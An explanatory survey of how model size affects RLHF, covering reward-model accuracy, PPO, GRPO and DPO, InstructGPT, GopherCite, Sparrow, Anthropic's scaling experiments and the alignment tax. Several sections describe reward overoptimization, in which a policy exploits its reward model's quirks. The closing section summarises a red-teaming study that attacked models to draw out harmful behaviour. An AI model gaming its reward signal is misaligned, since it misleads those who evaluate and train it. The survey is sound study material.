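# Model size in RLHF: what published experiments show about reward-model and policy size

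## How RLHF works and which of its models have a size to choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare several responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response. The language model, which researchers call the policy, then learns to write responses that score well. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022 and named the result InstructGPT. ChatGPT, Llama and Claude all went through some version of it.

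The size of each of these models is its parameter count, the number of learned weights, written in millions (M) or billions (B). The policy and the reward model can differ in size. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an introduction from 2022, listed systems that followed no common rule. OpenAI had trained a 175B policy with a 6B reward model, while DeepMind used 70B models for both. Despite this variation, the introduction offered the intuition that a model needs about as much capacity to judge a text as to write it.

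### The three training steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This produces the starting policy. It already follows instructions fairly well, but the examples only show it what to write, not which of two plausible responses is better.

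That information comes from the second step, reward-model training. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare per prompt. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number, the score, instead of probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word).

To get from scores to preferences, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 as

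$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If response 1 scores one point higher, the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

Training minimises the pairwise loss, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower, in which case the model gives the person's choice only a 27% probability. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's, and does so most strongly for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

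Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −2 and −3. A raw score of 3 from a small reward model therefore can't be compared with a 3 from a large one until someone puts them on a common scale.

In the third step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is the reward minus a penalty:

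$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is now than at the start. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

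Ouyang and colleagues used $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the policy makes every token of a 500-token response about 10.5% more likely than the starting policy did. The logarithm of the probability ratio is 0.1 per token and 50 for the whole response, so the penalty is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ point. To offset this penalty, the response has to score at least one point more than an alternative with no penalty, a lead that corresponds to a 73% preference.

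*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising movement away from the starting model. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Hugging Face's introduction warns that without it, optimisation can end in gibberish that scores well. Even with the penalty, InstructGPT lost some ability on standard language tests, a loss known as the alignment tax. In tests on the 1.3B model, Ouyang and colleagues could not remove this loss even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked much better.

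### Four networks, and the sizes that go with them

The algorithm in most early RLHF work is PPO (proximal policy optimization). A PPO run keeps four networks going at once.

| Network | Job during policy training | Weights | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Trained | Free choice |
| Reference | Supplies the starting probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | Same as the policy, since it is a copy |
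| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Frozen | Free choice |
| Value model | Predicts the score a half-written response will earn | Trained | Free in principle, often tied to another network |

The value model, or critic, predicts the score a response will earn from the reward model. The reward model gives only one score, at the end of a response that may run to hundreds of tokens, and PPO compares that score with the prediction to determine whether the response did well. If the value model predicted 1.5 and the response earned 2.5, PPO makes the tokens that led there more likely. If the prediction was 3.5, PPO makes them less likely.

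*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reward and value models can differ in architecture and parameters from the policy and its reference copy, so in principle a PPO run has three sizes to choose. In practice, the value model's size usually follows from another decision. In the standard recipe of *Efficient RLHF* (2023), the value model starts as a copy of the reward model and so has the same size. InstructGPT worked this way, with a 6B value model for policies of every size. In another set-up, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as common, the value model is an extra output attached to the policy and has no separate size. In a PPO study that follows the copying recipe, a larger reward model also brings a larger value model, and either could cause a difference in the results.

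A few recent experiments have varied only the value model. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a single small value model did worse than the usual one, which is the same size as the policy. It also reports that a group of small value models, with a correction based on how much they agreed, beat ordinary PPO on 4B and 8B policies. *HiPER* (2026) tested pairings such as a 7B policy with a 1.5B value model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and found that a moderately smaller value model stayed competitive.

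*Privy to the Foil* (2026) tested value models that received extra evidence to help their predictions. Small value models with this evidence reached an explained variance (the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for) of 0.655 and 0.632 on two policies, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for policy-sized value models without it. The information a value model receives seems to matter more than its size, at least on these tasks. However, all three papers concern reasoning or agent tasks, and predicting whether a maths answer will be correct may be easier or harder for a small model than predicting what a person will like.

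### What GRPO and DPO remove

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does not use a value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives as one reason that a value model is typically about as large as the policy and needs a comparable amount of memory and computation. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expected reward. It subtracts this average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the adjusted rewards are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The *DeepSeekMath* runs used groups of 64. GRPO still uses a policy, a reference model and a reward model, so the reward model's size is still a choice.

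Removing the value model seems to make little difference to performance in ordinary RLHF. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained the same 9B policy with a value model (PPO) and without one (GRPO), using a 32B reward model and four responses per prompt. The average benchmark score rose from 50.7 to 53.5 with PPO and to 53.6 with GRPO. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on small control problems and 96 on language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses, but GRPO caught up with large batches and sometimes overtook it. Open-source developers had mostly dropped value models after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, but Wei and colleagues describe interest in them as returning, so the value model's size is still relevant.

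DPO (direct preference optimization) removes more. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward $r$ is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the reward is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

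where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences. It cancels. That leaves the first term, $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy now makes the response than it did at the start. Call this term $s(y)$. Putting it in place of the reward model's score turns the pairwise loss into a loss on the policy itself:

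$$-\log \sigma\left(s(y_{\text{preferred}}) - s(y_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$ The policy trains directly on the human comparisons, with no sampling, no value model and no separate reward model. Only the policy and its reference copy are left, and they share one size. A DPO experiment can therefore show what happens as the policy grows. In its usual form it cannot show anything about the size of a reward model, because the policy is doing that job too.

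### Outcomes that size can change

Studies of size measure different things, and a good part of the apparent disagreement between them comes from this.

The easiest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons that it did not train on, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. InstructGPT's 6B reward model scored 72.4% on contractors whose choices it had learned from and 69.6% on contractors whose choices it had not. The training contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. On data this noisy, a larger reward model has limited room to score higher, even if it is better. The comparisons also stay fixed while the policy changes, so high accuracy on them does not guarantee accurate scores for the unfamiliar responses that the policy writes late in training.

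The final quality of the policy is closer to what a user would care about. Ouyang and colleagues measured it by having contractors compare every model's responses with those of one fixed opponent, the 175B SFT model. The gain is how much the policy improved over its own starting point. In an invented example of how the two can diverge, researchers train a 2B and a 20B policy against the same reward model and measure how often people prefer each policy's responses to those of one fixed opponent.

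| Invented policy | Win rate after SFT | Win rate after RLHF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| 20B | 60% | 72% | 12 points |

The 20B policy ended well ahead but gained less than half as much. In this table, then, larger policies do better after RLHF but benefit less from it. The third column is the relevant one for choosing a model to deploy, and the fourth for deciding where RLHF is worth the money.

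Hou and colleagues found that with a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B. They call this inverse scaling, but the term describes the gain and doesn't mean that the 200B policy performed worse than the 9B one. The gain may have shrunk because the larger policy had fewer mistakes left to fix, or because the reward model was too weak to detect the ones that remained.

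Percentages add a further trap, since they squeeze together near the top. In Bradley–Terry terms a rise from 30% to 55% and a rise from 80% to 92% are the same improvement, about 1.05 points of score difference, yet one looks twice as large as the other. (In the invented table the 20B policy gains less on this scale as well, about 0.54 points.)

Finally, too much training can do harm. The score that the policy trains to raise is called the proxy reward, because it only stands in for what people want. Researchers check it against a more trusted score, the gold reward. Both rise early in training, but past some point the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as this regime. Researchers usually locate the gold reward's peak by KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its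 starting point.

This outcome does not necessarily change with the gain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared a 1.2B and a 6B policy trained against the same reward model. The 6B policy did better overall and gained less, as in the invented table. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Their gold reward came from InstructGPT's 6B reward model because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. A "better" response in these experiments is therefore one that that model would score higher.

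## 2019–2022: The first language-model systems and the sizes they used

OpenAI and DeepMind built five of the best-known early systems that applied RLHF to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training GPT-2 to continue book passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) focuses on summaries and uses larger models. InstructGPT followed in March 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022), published the same month, describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), published that September, describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

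The reward models in these systems ranged from more than four times the policy's size to a fortieth of it.

| Paper | Policy | Reward model | Stated reason for the reward model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M | 774M | None for the size. The reward model starts from the policy's own pretrained model because it has to understand language |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B and 6.7B | Same as the policy | None |
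| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | Saves compute; 175B training could be unstable; one reward model makes policies easier to compare |
| Menick and colleagues (GopherCite) | 280B | 7B | None where they describe the reward model |
| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | 70B | 70B | None for the size. Models built on the same base can share layers, which saves memory |

### Equal sizes in OpenAI's first experiments

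Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model by putting a new output layer on the same 774M-parameter GPT-2 that the policy started from, so the two were equal in size. They reasoned that a reward model "needs to understand language", which justifies starting from a language model but not specifically the policy's. They did not report trying a smaller or larger reward model.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) tested RLHF on a 124M model with simulated labelers. A small classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive each text was, and the simulated labeler always picked the continuation with the highest score. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, RLHF raised the scores of the model's text nearly as much as training on the classifier's score directly. So a 124M model could learn from preference labels when the preference was simple and the labels were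 consistent.

Human labels were much less consistent. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with the hired labelers 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The summarisation policies copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred these copies even to human-written summaries, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. A larger reward model would presumably have learned to score copying highly too.

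In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used larger models than the 2019 work, but they also worked much more closely with their labelers, collected comparisons in large batches and gave the value model separate weights from the policy. The improvement over 2019 is therefore poor evidence about the effect of model size. Their comparison of 1.3B and 6.7B models is better evidence because it uses the same task and data collection method.

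"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one written by the post's author. They preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries 61% of the time after RLHF, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised learning. The 6.7B RLHF policy did significantly better than the 1.3B one. RLHF also made the summaries longer, which let them include more information. After a correction for length, which lowered the figure by about five points, people still preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

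However, the reward model and value model were also 6.7B in the larger run and 1.3B in the smaller one, so the extra quality could have come from a better policy, a better reward model or both.

In a separate experiment on reward models alone, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven models, from 160M to 13B parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, going from 1.3B to 6.7B, or about 2.4 doublings, should add about 4.3 points. Getting the same gain from data alone would take nearly four doublings, or about 15 times as many comparisons. Human comparisons are slow to collect (this dataset took thousands of hours of labelers' time), so using a larger reward model could be a cheaper way to raise accuracy.

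The 1.3B and 6.7B reward models also went through some harder tests:

| Test | 1.3B | 6.7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with labelers on summaries of news articles, a type of text it had not trained on | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers a summary after a person has improved it with a small edit | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers a summary to a copy with the people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% | – |

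On news articles the gap is 4.1 points, close to what the rule predicts. The larger model agrees with labelers almost as often as they agree with one another, which leaves little room for a 13B or 175B model to show an advantage. The role-reversal test has a clearer right answer, and the larger model makes fewer than half as many mistakes on it as the smaller one. The larger model is still biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improves a summary but makes it shorter, the 6.7B model prefers the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

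Stiennon and colleagues also used the probability that a supervised model assigns to a summary to measure its quality. On pairs of summaries written by RLHF policies, this measure agreed with people no more than half the time, and a larger supervised model did not reliably do better. Reward models trained on comparisons agreed with people 62% of the time on such pairs.

All this was expensive for 2020. Training the 6.7B policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days.

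### InstructGPT's 6B reward model

For InstructGPT, OpenAI stopped matching the reward model's size to the policy's. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters and used one 6B reward model for all three. The reward model was about 4.6 times the size of the smallest policy and about 1/29 the size of the largest.

Compute was the most obvious reason to use a 6B reward model with a 175B policy. A 175B reward model would have meant a 175B value model too, bringing a PPO run to 700B weights, including the policy and its reference copy. With 6B reward and value models, the total is 362B. The saving in training is larger than these totals suggest, because PPO must update the value model's weights as well as store them.

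The 175B reward models were also less stable to train than the 6B models, which trained stably across a wide range of learning rates. The 175B models could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, which agrees with the trend in the 2020 experiment, but Ouyang and colleagues considered them less suitable as a starting point for the value model. A lab could avoid the value-model problem by starting that model from something else and using the 175B reward model only to score finished responses, or by using GRPO, which has no value model. The instability may also have been specific to that period, since later teams have trained large reward models stably.

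Neither reason would matter much if a 6B reward model produced worse policies, but Ouyang and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". They give no win rates and do not name the policy sizes they tried. Their labels were noisy enough that a small test could easily have missed a modest advantage for the larger reward model. Still, of the evidence in these five papers, this remark comes closest to a direct test of how reward-model size affects the finished policy.

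The InstructGPT paper's last reason for using a single reward model is that it makes the effect of policy size easier to see, though a reward model of any fixed size would do this. Because the reward model stays the same while the policy grows, InstructGPT is a cleaner experiment on policy size than the 2020 one, but it doesn't show what a larger reward model would have added.

The choice of 6B starting model seems to have mattered little for InstructGPT's reward model. The final version started from a GPT-3 model already tuned on public question-answering and reasoning tasks, "mostly for historical reasons", but starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. Training length mattered more. Several passes over the comparisons quickly overfitted the reward model, so it was trained for only one.

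### What the 1.3B result shows

InstructGPT's best-known result is that contractors preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model to the 175B GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. Only the smaller model had any RLHF, so the comparison can't show that size matters little once a model has had RLHF, though people often cite it as evidence of this. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and it often did so when a user wanted something else.

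In one example that Ouyang and colleagues picked to show how GPT-3 and InstructGPT differ, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. The 175B GPT-3 responded with a list of more story assignments, while the 175B InstructGPT wrote the story. Both models have the same size and architecture, so their training explains the different responses.

A good prompt recovers part of this difference without training. Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt with a few worked examples to get it to follow instructions. On the Bradley–Terry scale those are leads of about 1.73 and 0.90 points, so the prompt closed nearly half the gap. The 1.3B InstructGPT was still preferred to the prompted 175B GPT-3, although this comparison is also between a tuned model and an untuned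 one.

Among the InstructGPT models, larger policies did better after RLHF, even though the reward model used to train them stayed the same size. Ouyang and colleagues plot each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model, and InstructGPT's rises from 1.3B to 6B and again to 175B. Their summary of the results gives InstructGPT's win rate as 73.4% without stating the model's size. This is presumably the 175B model, since the figures beside it, 26.8% and 29.8%, are for 175B models tuned on two public collections of language tasks.

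Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the choice of prompts had favoured InstructGPT. Most of the test prompts came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. On prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results changed little, though InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

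On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness with questions that invite common misconceptions, models trained with RLHF generally did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3B InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Some of the paper's other results don't show the effect of size because they are averaged over the three model sizes. For example, on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

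Training the 175B InstructGPT policy took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second), under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The 1.3B result indicates that RLHF did more to make the model helpful on customers' requests than a hundredfold increase in size had done. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for those requests, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones.

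### DeepMind's two choices

Of the five systems, GopherCite had the policy and reward model that differed most in size. Its policy was the 280B Gopher, and its reward model started from the 7B model of the same family. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers. It learned to predict which answer people preferred, and also whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

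This small reward model clearly helped a policy 40 times its size. Menick and colleagues used it for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On 115 factual questions, raters found the SFT policy's first answer both plausible and supported 50.4% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised that to 80.0%. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with no selection afterwards, reached 60.9%. On 121 questions that called for longer explanations, best-of-64 raised the SFT policy's score from 36.4% to 57.9%, and combining reinforcement learning with best-of-16 reached 66.9%. The margins of error are six to eight points, too small to account for the main gains.

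The task may have suited a small reward model because checking whether a short quotation supports a claim is easier than finding the quotation. The policy had to read up to 4,096 tokens of search results, find a relevant passage and write an answer. The reward model received only the question, the answer and the quoted passage, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to work from the same material as the human raters. A 7B reward model can therefore improve a 280B policy on this task, but without a larger reward model for comparison, we can't tell how much better the policy could have become.

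Six months later DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot with reward models as large as its policy. Glaese and colleagues started every part of the system from Chinchilla 70B. Some reward models scored overall preference, and another estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule, such as a ban on giving financial advice. The team trained the policy with A2C, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like PPO, uses a value model.

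Running so many 70B models at once would ordinarily take a lot of memory. Glaese and colleagues reduced it by freezing the bottom 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and training only the top 16, so that all the models could share one copy of the frozen layers. Five such models would require storing 144 layers (64 shared, plus 16 for each model) instead of 400.

Sharing layers this way changes OpenAI's efficiency argument for a small reward model. A reward model as large as the policy needs extra memory only for its top layers, while a 7B reward model from another base could share no layers and would need memory for all of them. Only about a fifth of the layers in each of Sparrow's 70B reward models were trained on human feedback, so they are not directly comparable with a 70B reward model in which every layer was trained.

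Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it do so, and raters preferred it to versions of Chinchilla that were only prompted. Those results come from the rules, the web search and the training conversations as well as the reward models. DeepMind also changed the task and the base model between GopherCite and Sparrow, so we can't tell from comparing them whether moving from a 7B to a 70B judge helped.

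### Hugging Face's guess about capacity

In Hugging Face's December 2022 introduction to RLHF, Nathan Lambert and his co-authors found no clear answer on which model makes the best starting point and no agreed best base for a reward model. They described the design options in RLHF as largely unexplored. Their list of size ratios leaves out the most lopsided pair, GopherCite's 280B and 7B. It also gives the range of Anthropic's models as 10B to 52B, but an earlier passage in the same article gives 10M to 52B, and Anthropic's 2022 paper gives 13M to 52B.

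The 2020 summarisation work gives some support to the guess that judging a text takes about as much capacity as writing it. Larger reward models were more accurate, and they detected when a summary reversed people's roles, which smaller ones missed. A policy that writes more sophisticated text can also make more sophisticated mistakes, which a weak reward model may score highly.

However, the 1.3B reward model already caught 93% of the reversed roles, and GopherCite's 7B reward model improved a policy 40 times its size. Recognising a good answer can take much less ability than producing one, particularly when the evidence is on the page. The gap probably depends on the task, and judging a summary of a Reddit post is very different from judging a legal argument or a large program. A proper test would train one policy against reward models of several sizes and have people judge the results.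 None of the five papers reports such a test, apart from OpenAI's remark about its preliminary experiments.

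## 2022–2023: Anthropic's experiments across model sizes

The systems of 2019–2022 came in at most three policy sizes, too few to show a steady trend. Anthropic built seven language models with 13M, 42M, 197M, 810M, 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried simple alignment methods on these models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained the same models with RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

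The simplest method was a prompt containing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the 13B and 52B models better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered performance slightly, and model size made little difference. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and the reduction was greater in larger models when they had to continue a toxic opening. None of these models had been through RLHF, so larger models were already easier to turn into assistants before reinforcement learning.

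Askell and colleagues also found that models trained to rank responses did much better than models trained to imitate good ones on tasks where quality comes in many grades, such as summarisation. The lead often grew with model size. They therefore expected RLHF to improve roughly in step with the preference model, which is Anthropic's name for the reward model.

### Preference-model accuracy

Crowdworkers produced the comparisons by holding open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, nearly always a 52B one, and choosing between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful response, while in others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Most of the experiments used about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

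Bai and colleagues trained preference models of all seven sizes, with a single pass over the data. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by a roughly constant amount each time the model or the dataset doubled in size. For helpfulness alone, they fitted the formula

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, as elsewhere in the paper, the formula gives these accuracies:

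| Preference model | 20,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons | 80,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13M | 63.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| 810M | 66.5% | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| 52B | 69.5% | 70.5% | 71.5% |

Moving up one model size adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and so does doubling the data. Across the series, the largest model is 4,000 times the size of the smallest, but accuracy varies by less than six points.

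Reward-model size mattered much less in Anthropic's dialogue experiments than in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, where doubling the size added more than three times as much accuracy. Going from 1.3B to 6.7B parameters improved accuracy as much as using about 15 times as many comparisons in the summarisation work, but only as much as using a little over twice as many in the dialogue fit.

Noisy labels may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The data matters too. When Bai and colleagues trained their own models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted the results. They suspected this was related to the 6B model that wrote the summaries. A lab therefore can't use the rate from one dataset to choose a reward-model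 size for another.

Comparing responses also gets harder as the policy improves. Anthropic's final preference model scored 74% on comparisons of responses from its earliest models, 70% on responses that an earlier preference model had already selected, and 67% on responses from RLHF policies. Telling two good responses apart may require a more capable preference model, but the 52B model still made some bad mistakes, such as strongly preferring a fluent, inaccurate account of US presidential elections to a response that admitted not knowing the answer.

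### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since the easiest way to avoid doing harm is to refuse. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons usually gave the higher score to the more harmful response.

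Larger preference models learned both standards better and were less sensitive to the mixture. In a second experiment, increasing the weight on harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13M model but only 1.5% in the 52B model. The researchers suggest that a preference model first has to recognise whether a request is harmful and then apply the right standard, and that larger models may be better at the first step. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a lab using a small preference model has to be more careful about the balance of its data.

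### The split-data test

Bai and colleagues tested whether a preference model stays reliable when a policy is trained against it. They split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained a policy against a model from the first half and scored its responses with both that model and one from the second half. If the first model's score rises faster than the second's, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the model it was trained against. This gap is a warning sign of overoptimization, although the second score may still be rising when the gap appears.

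In the run the paper shows in most detail, the two scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples and then separated. To see the effect of size, the researchers trained all seven policy sizes twice, once against a 52B preference model and once against a preference model the same size as the policy. The policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on a 52B preference model trained on the other half of the data.

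Each small policy appears in both experiments, so this comparison separates the effect of reward-model size from that of policy size, which none of the 2019–2022 systems did. However, a 52B model scored the results instead of people. It was trained from the same base model, with data from the same crowdworkers, as the 52B model used in training, so it probably shared some of that model's mistakes and favoured policies trained against it. Some runs, mostly with the smaller models, also became unstable and ended early, and responses were limited to 32 tokens. This is good evidence that very small preference models are easier to exploit, but weaker evidence of how much it helps to go from, say, 13B to 52B.

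Policy size had a more regular effect. When policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model, their scores rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Larger policies started with higher scores and gained about as much as smaller ones for the same divergence. Judged by crowdworkers' choices, RLHF also improved policies of all sizes by roughly the same amount on a Bradley–Terry scale. This differs from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's result, in which the larger of two policies gained less.

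### The alignment tax

Unlike OpenAI with InstructGPT, Bai and colleagues did not mix pretraining text into the RLHF updates. They compared each plain language model with its RLHF version on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science) and TriviaQA.

The smaller models got worse after RLHF, a loss that the paper calls "severe". The 13B and 52B models improved on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt contained only the question. When it also contained worked examples, they did about as well as before RLHF. This suggests that RLHF added little knowledge and mainly helped the large models work out what kind of answer was expected, as worked examples also do.

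Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at about 10B parameters. Their series has no model between 2.7B and 13B, so the change could come anywhere in that range.

The pattern was the same for programming. The researchers applied RLHF on ordinary conversations to models already tuned on Python code, with almost no code in the feedback data. Small models got worse at writing working functions and large models got better. The large models' gains were modest, and a prompt with a few coding examples helped slightly more than RLHF did.

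Bai and colleagues suggest two main reasons why small models lost ability after RLHF. First, nearly all the comparisons were between responses from 52B models, which look quite different from a small model's, so the preference models may have guided small policies badly. Second, earlier research had found that larger models forget less of their earlier training when trained on something new. Bai and colleagues tested neither explanation, though they could have tested the first by collecting comparisons between a 2.7B model's responses and checking whether a 2.7B policy trained using those comparisons still lost ability.

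The multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the difference because they listed the possible answers, a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones. But the programming test, which checks whether code runs correctly, shows the same pattern, so format can't be the whole explanation.

Before RLHF, the team trained every policy to behave as if it had been given the prompt of example conversations. That prompt alone had made small models worse at coding in 2021, so this earlier training may account for part of the apparent performance loss from RLHF.

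Later research has neither confirmed nor revised the 10B threshold. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how safety-related properties change with model size, but its evidence on how the alignment tax varies with size still comes from Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) measures forgetting in an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. The tax is evidently still a concern at those sizes, but testing one size from each family can't show at what size it disappears. Modern 7B models were also trained on far more text than the 400 billion tokens used for Anthropic's models, so there is little reason to expect the same threshold.

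### Resistance to red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find harmful behaviour. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model
- a model with the prompt of example conversations
- a model that wrote 16 responses, from which a preference model picked the two least harmful
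- a model trained with RLHF

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to scores from a preference model, while the other three versions stayed about the same. The attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and these ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Both measures have problems. The RLHF models were trained to raise this kind of preference-model score, so a good score is partly to be expected. The human ratings were noisy. When reviewers rated a sample of the attacks again, agreement was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

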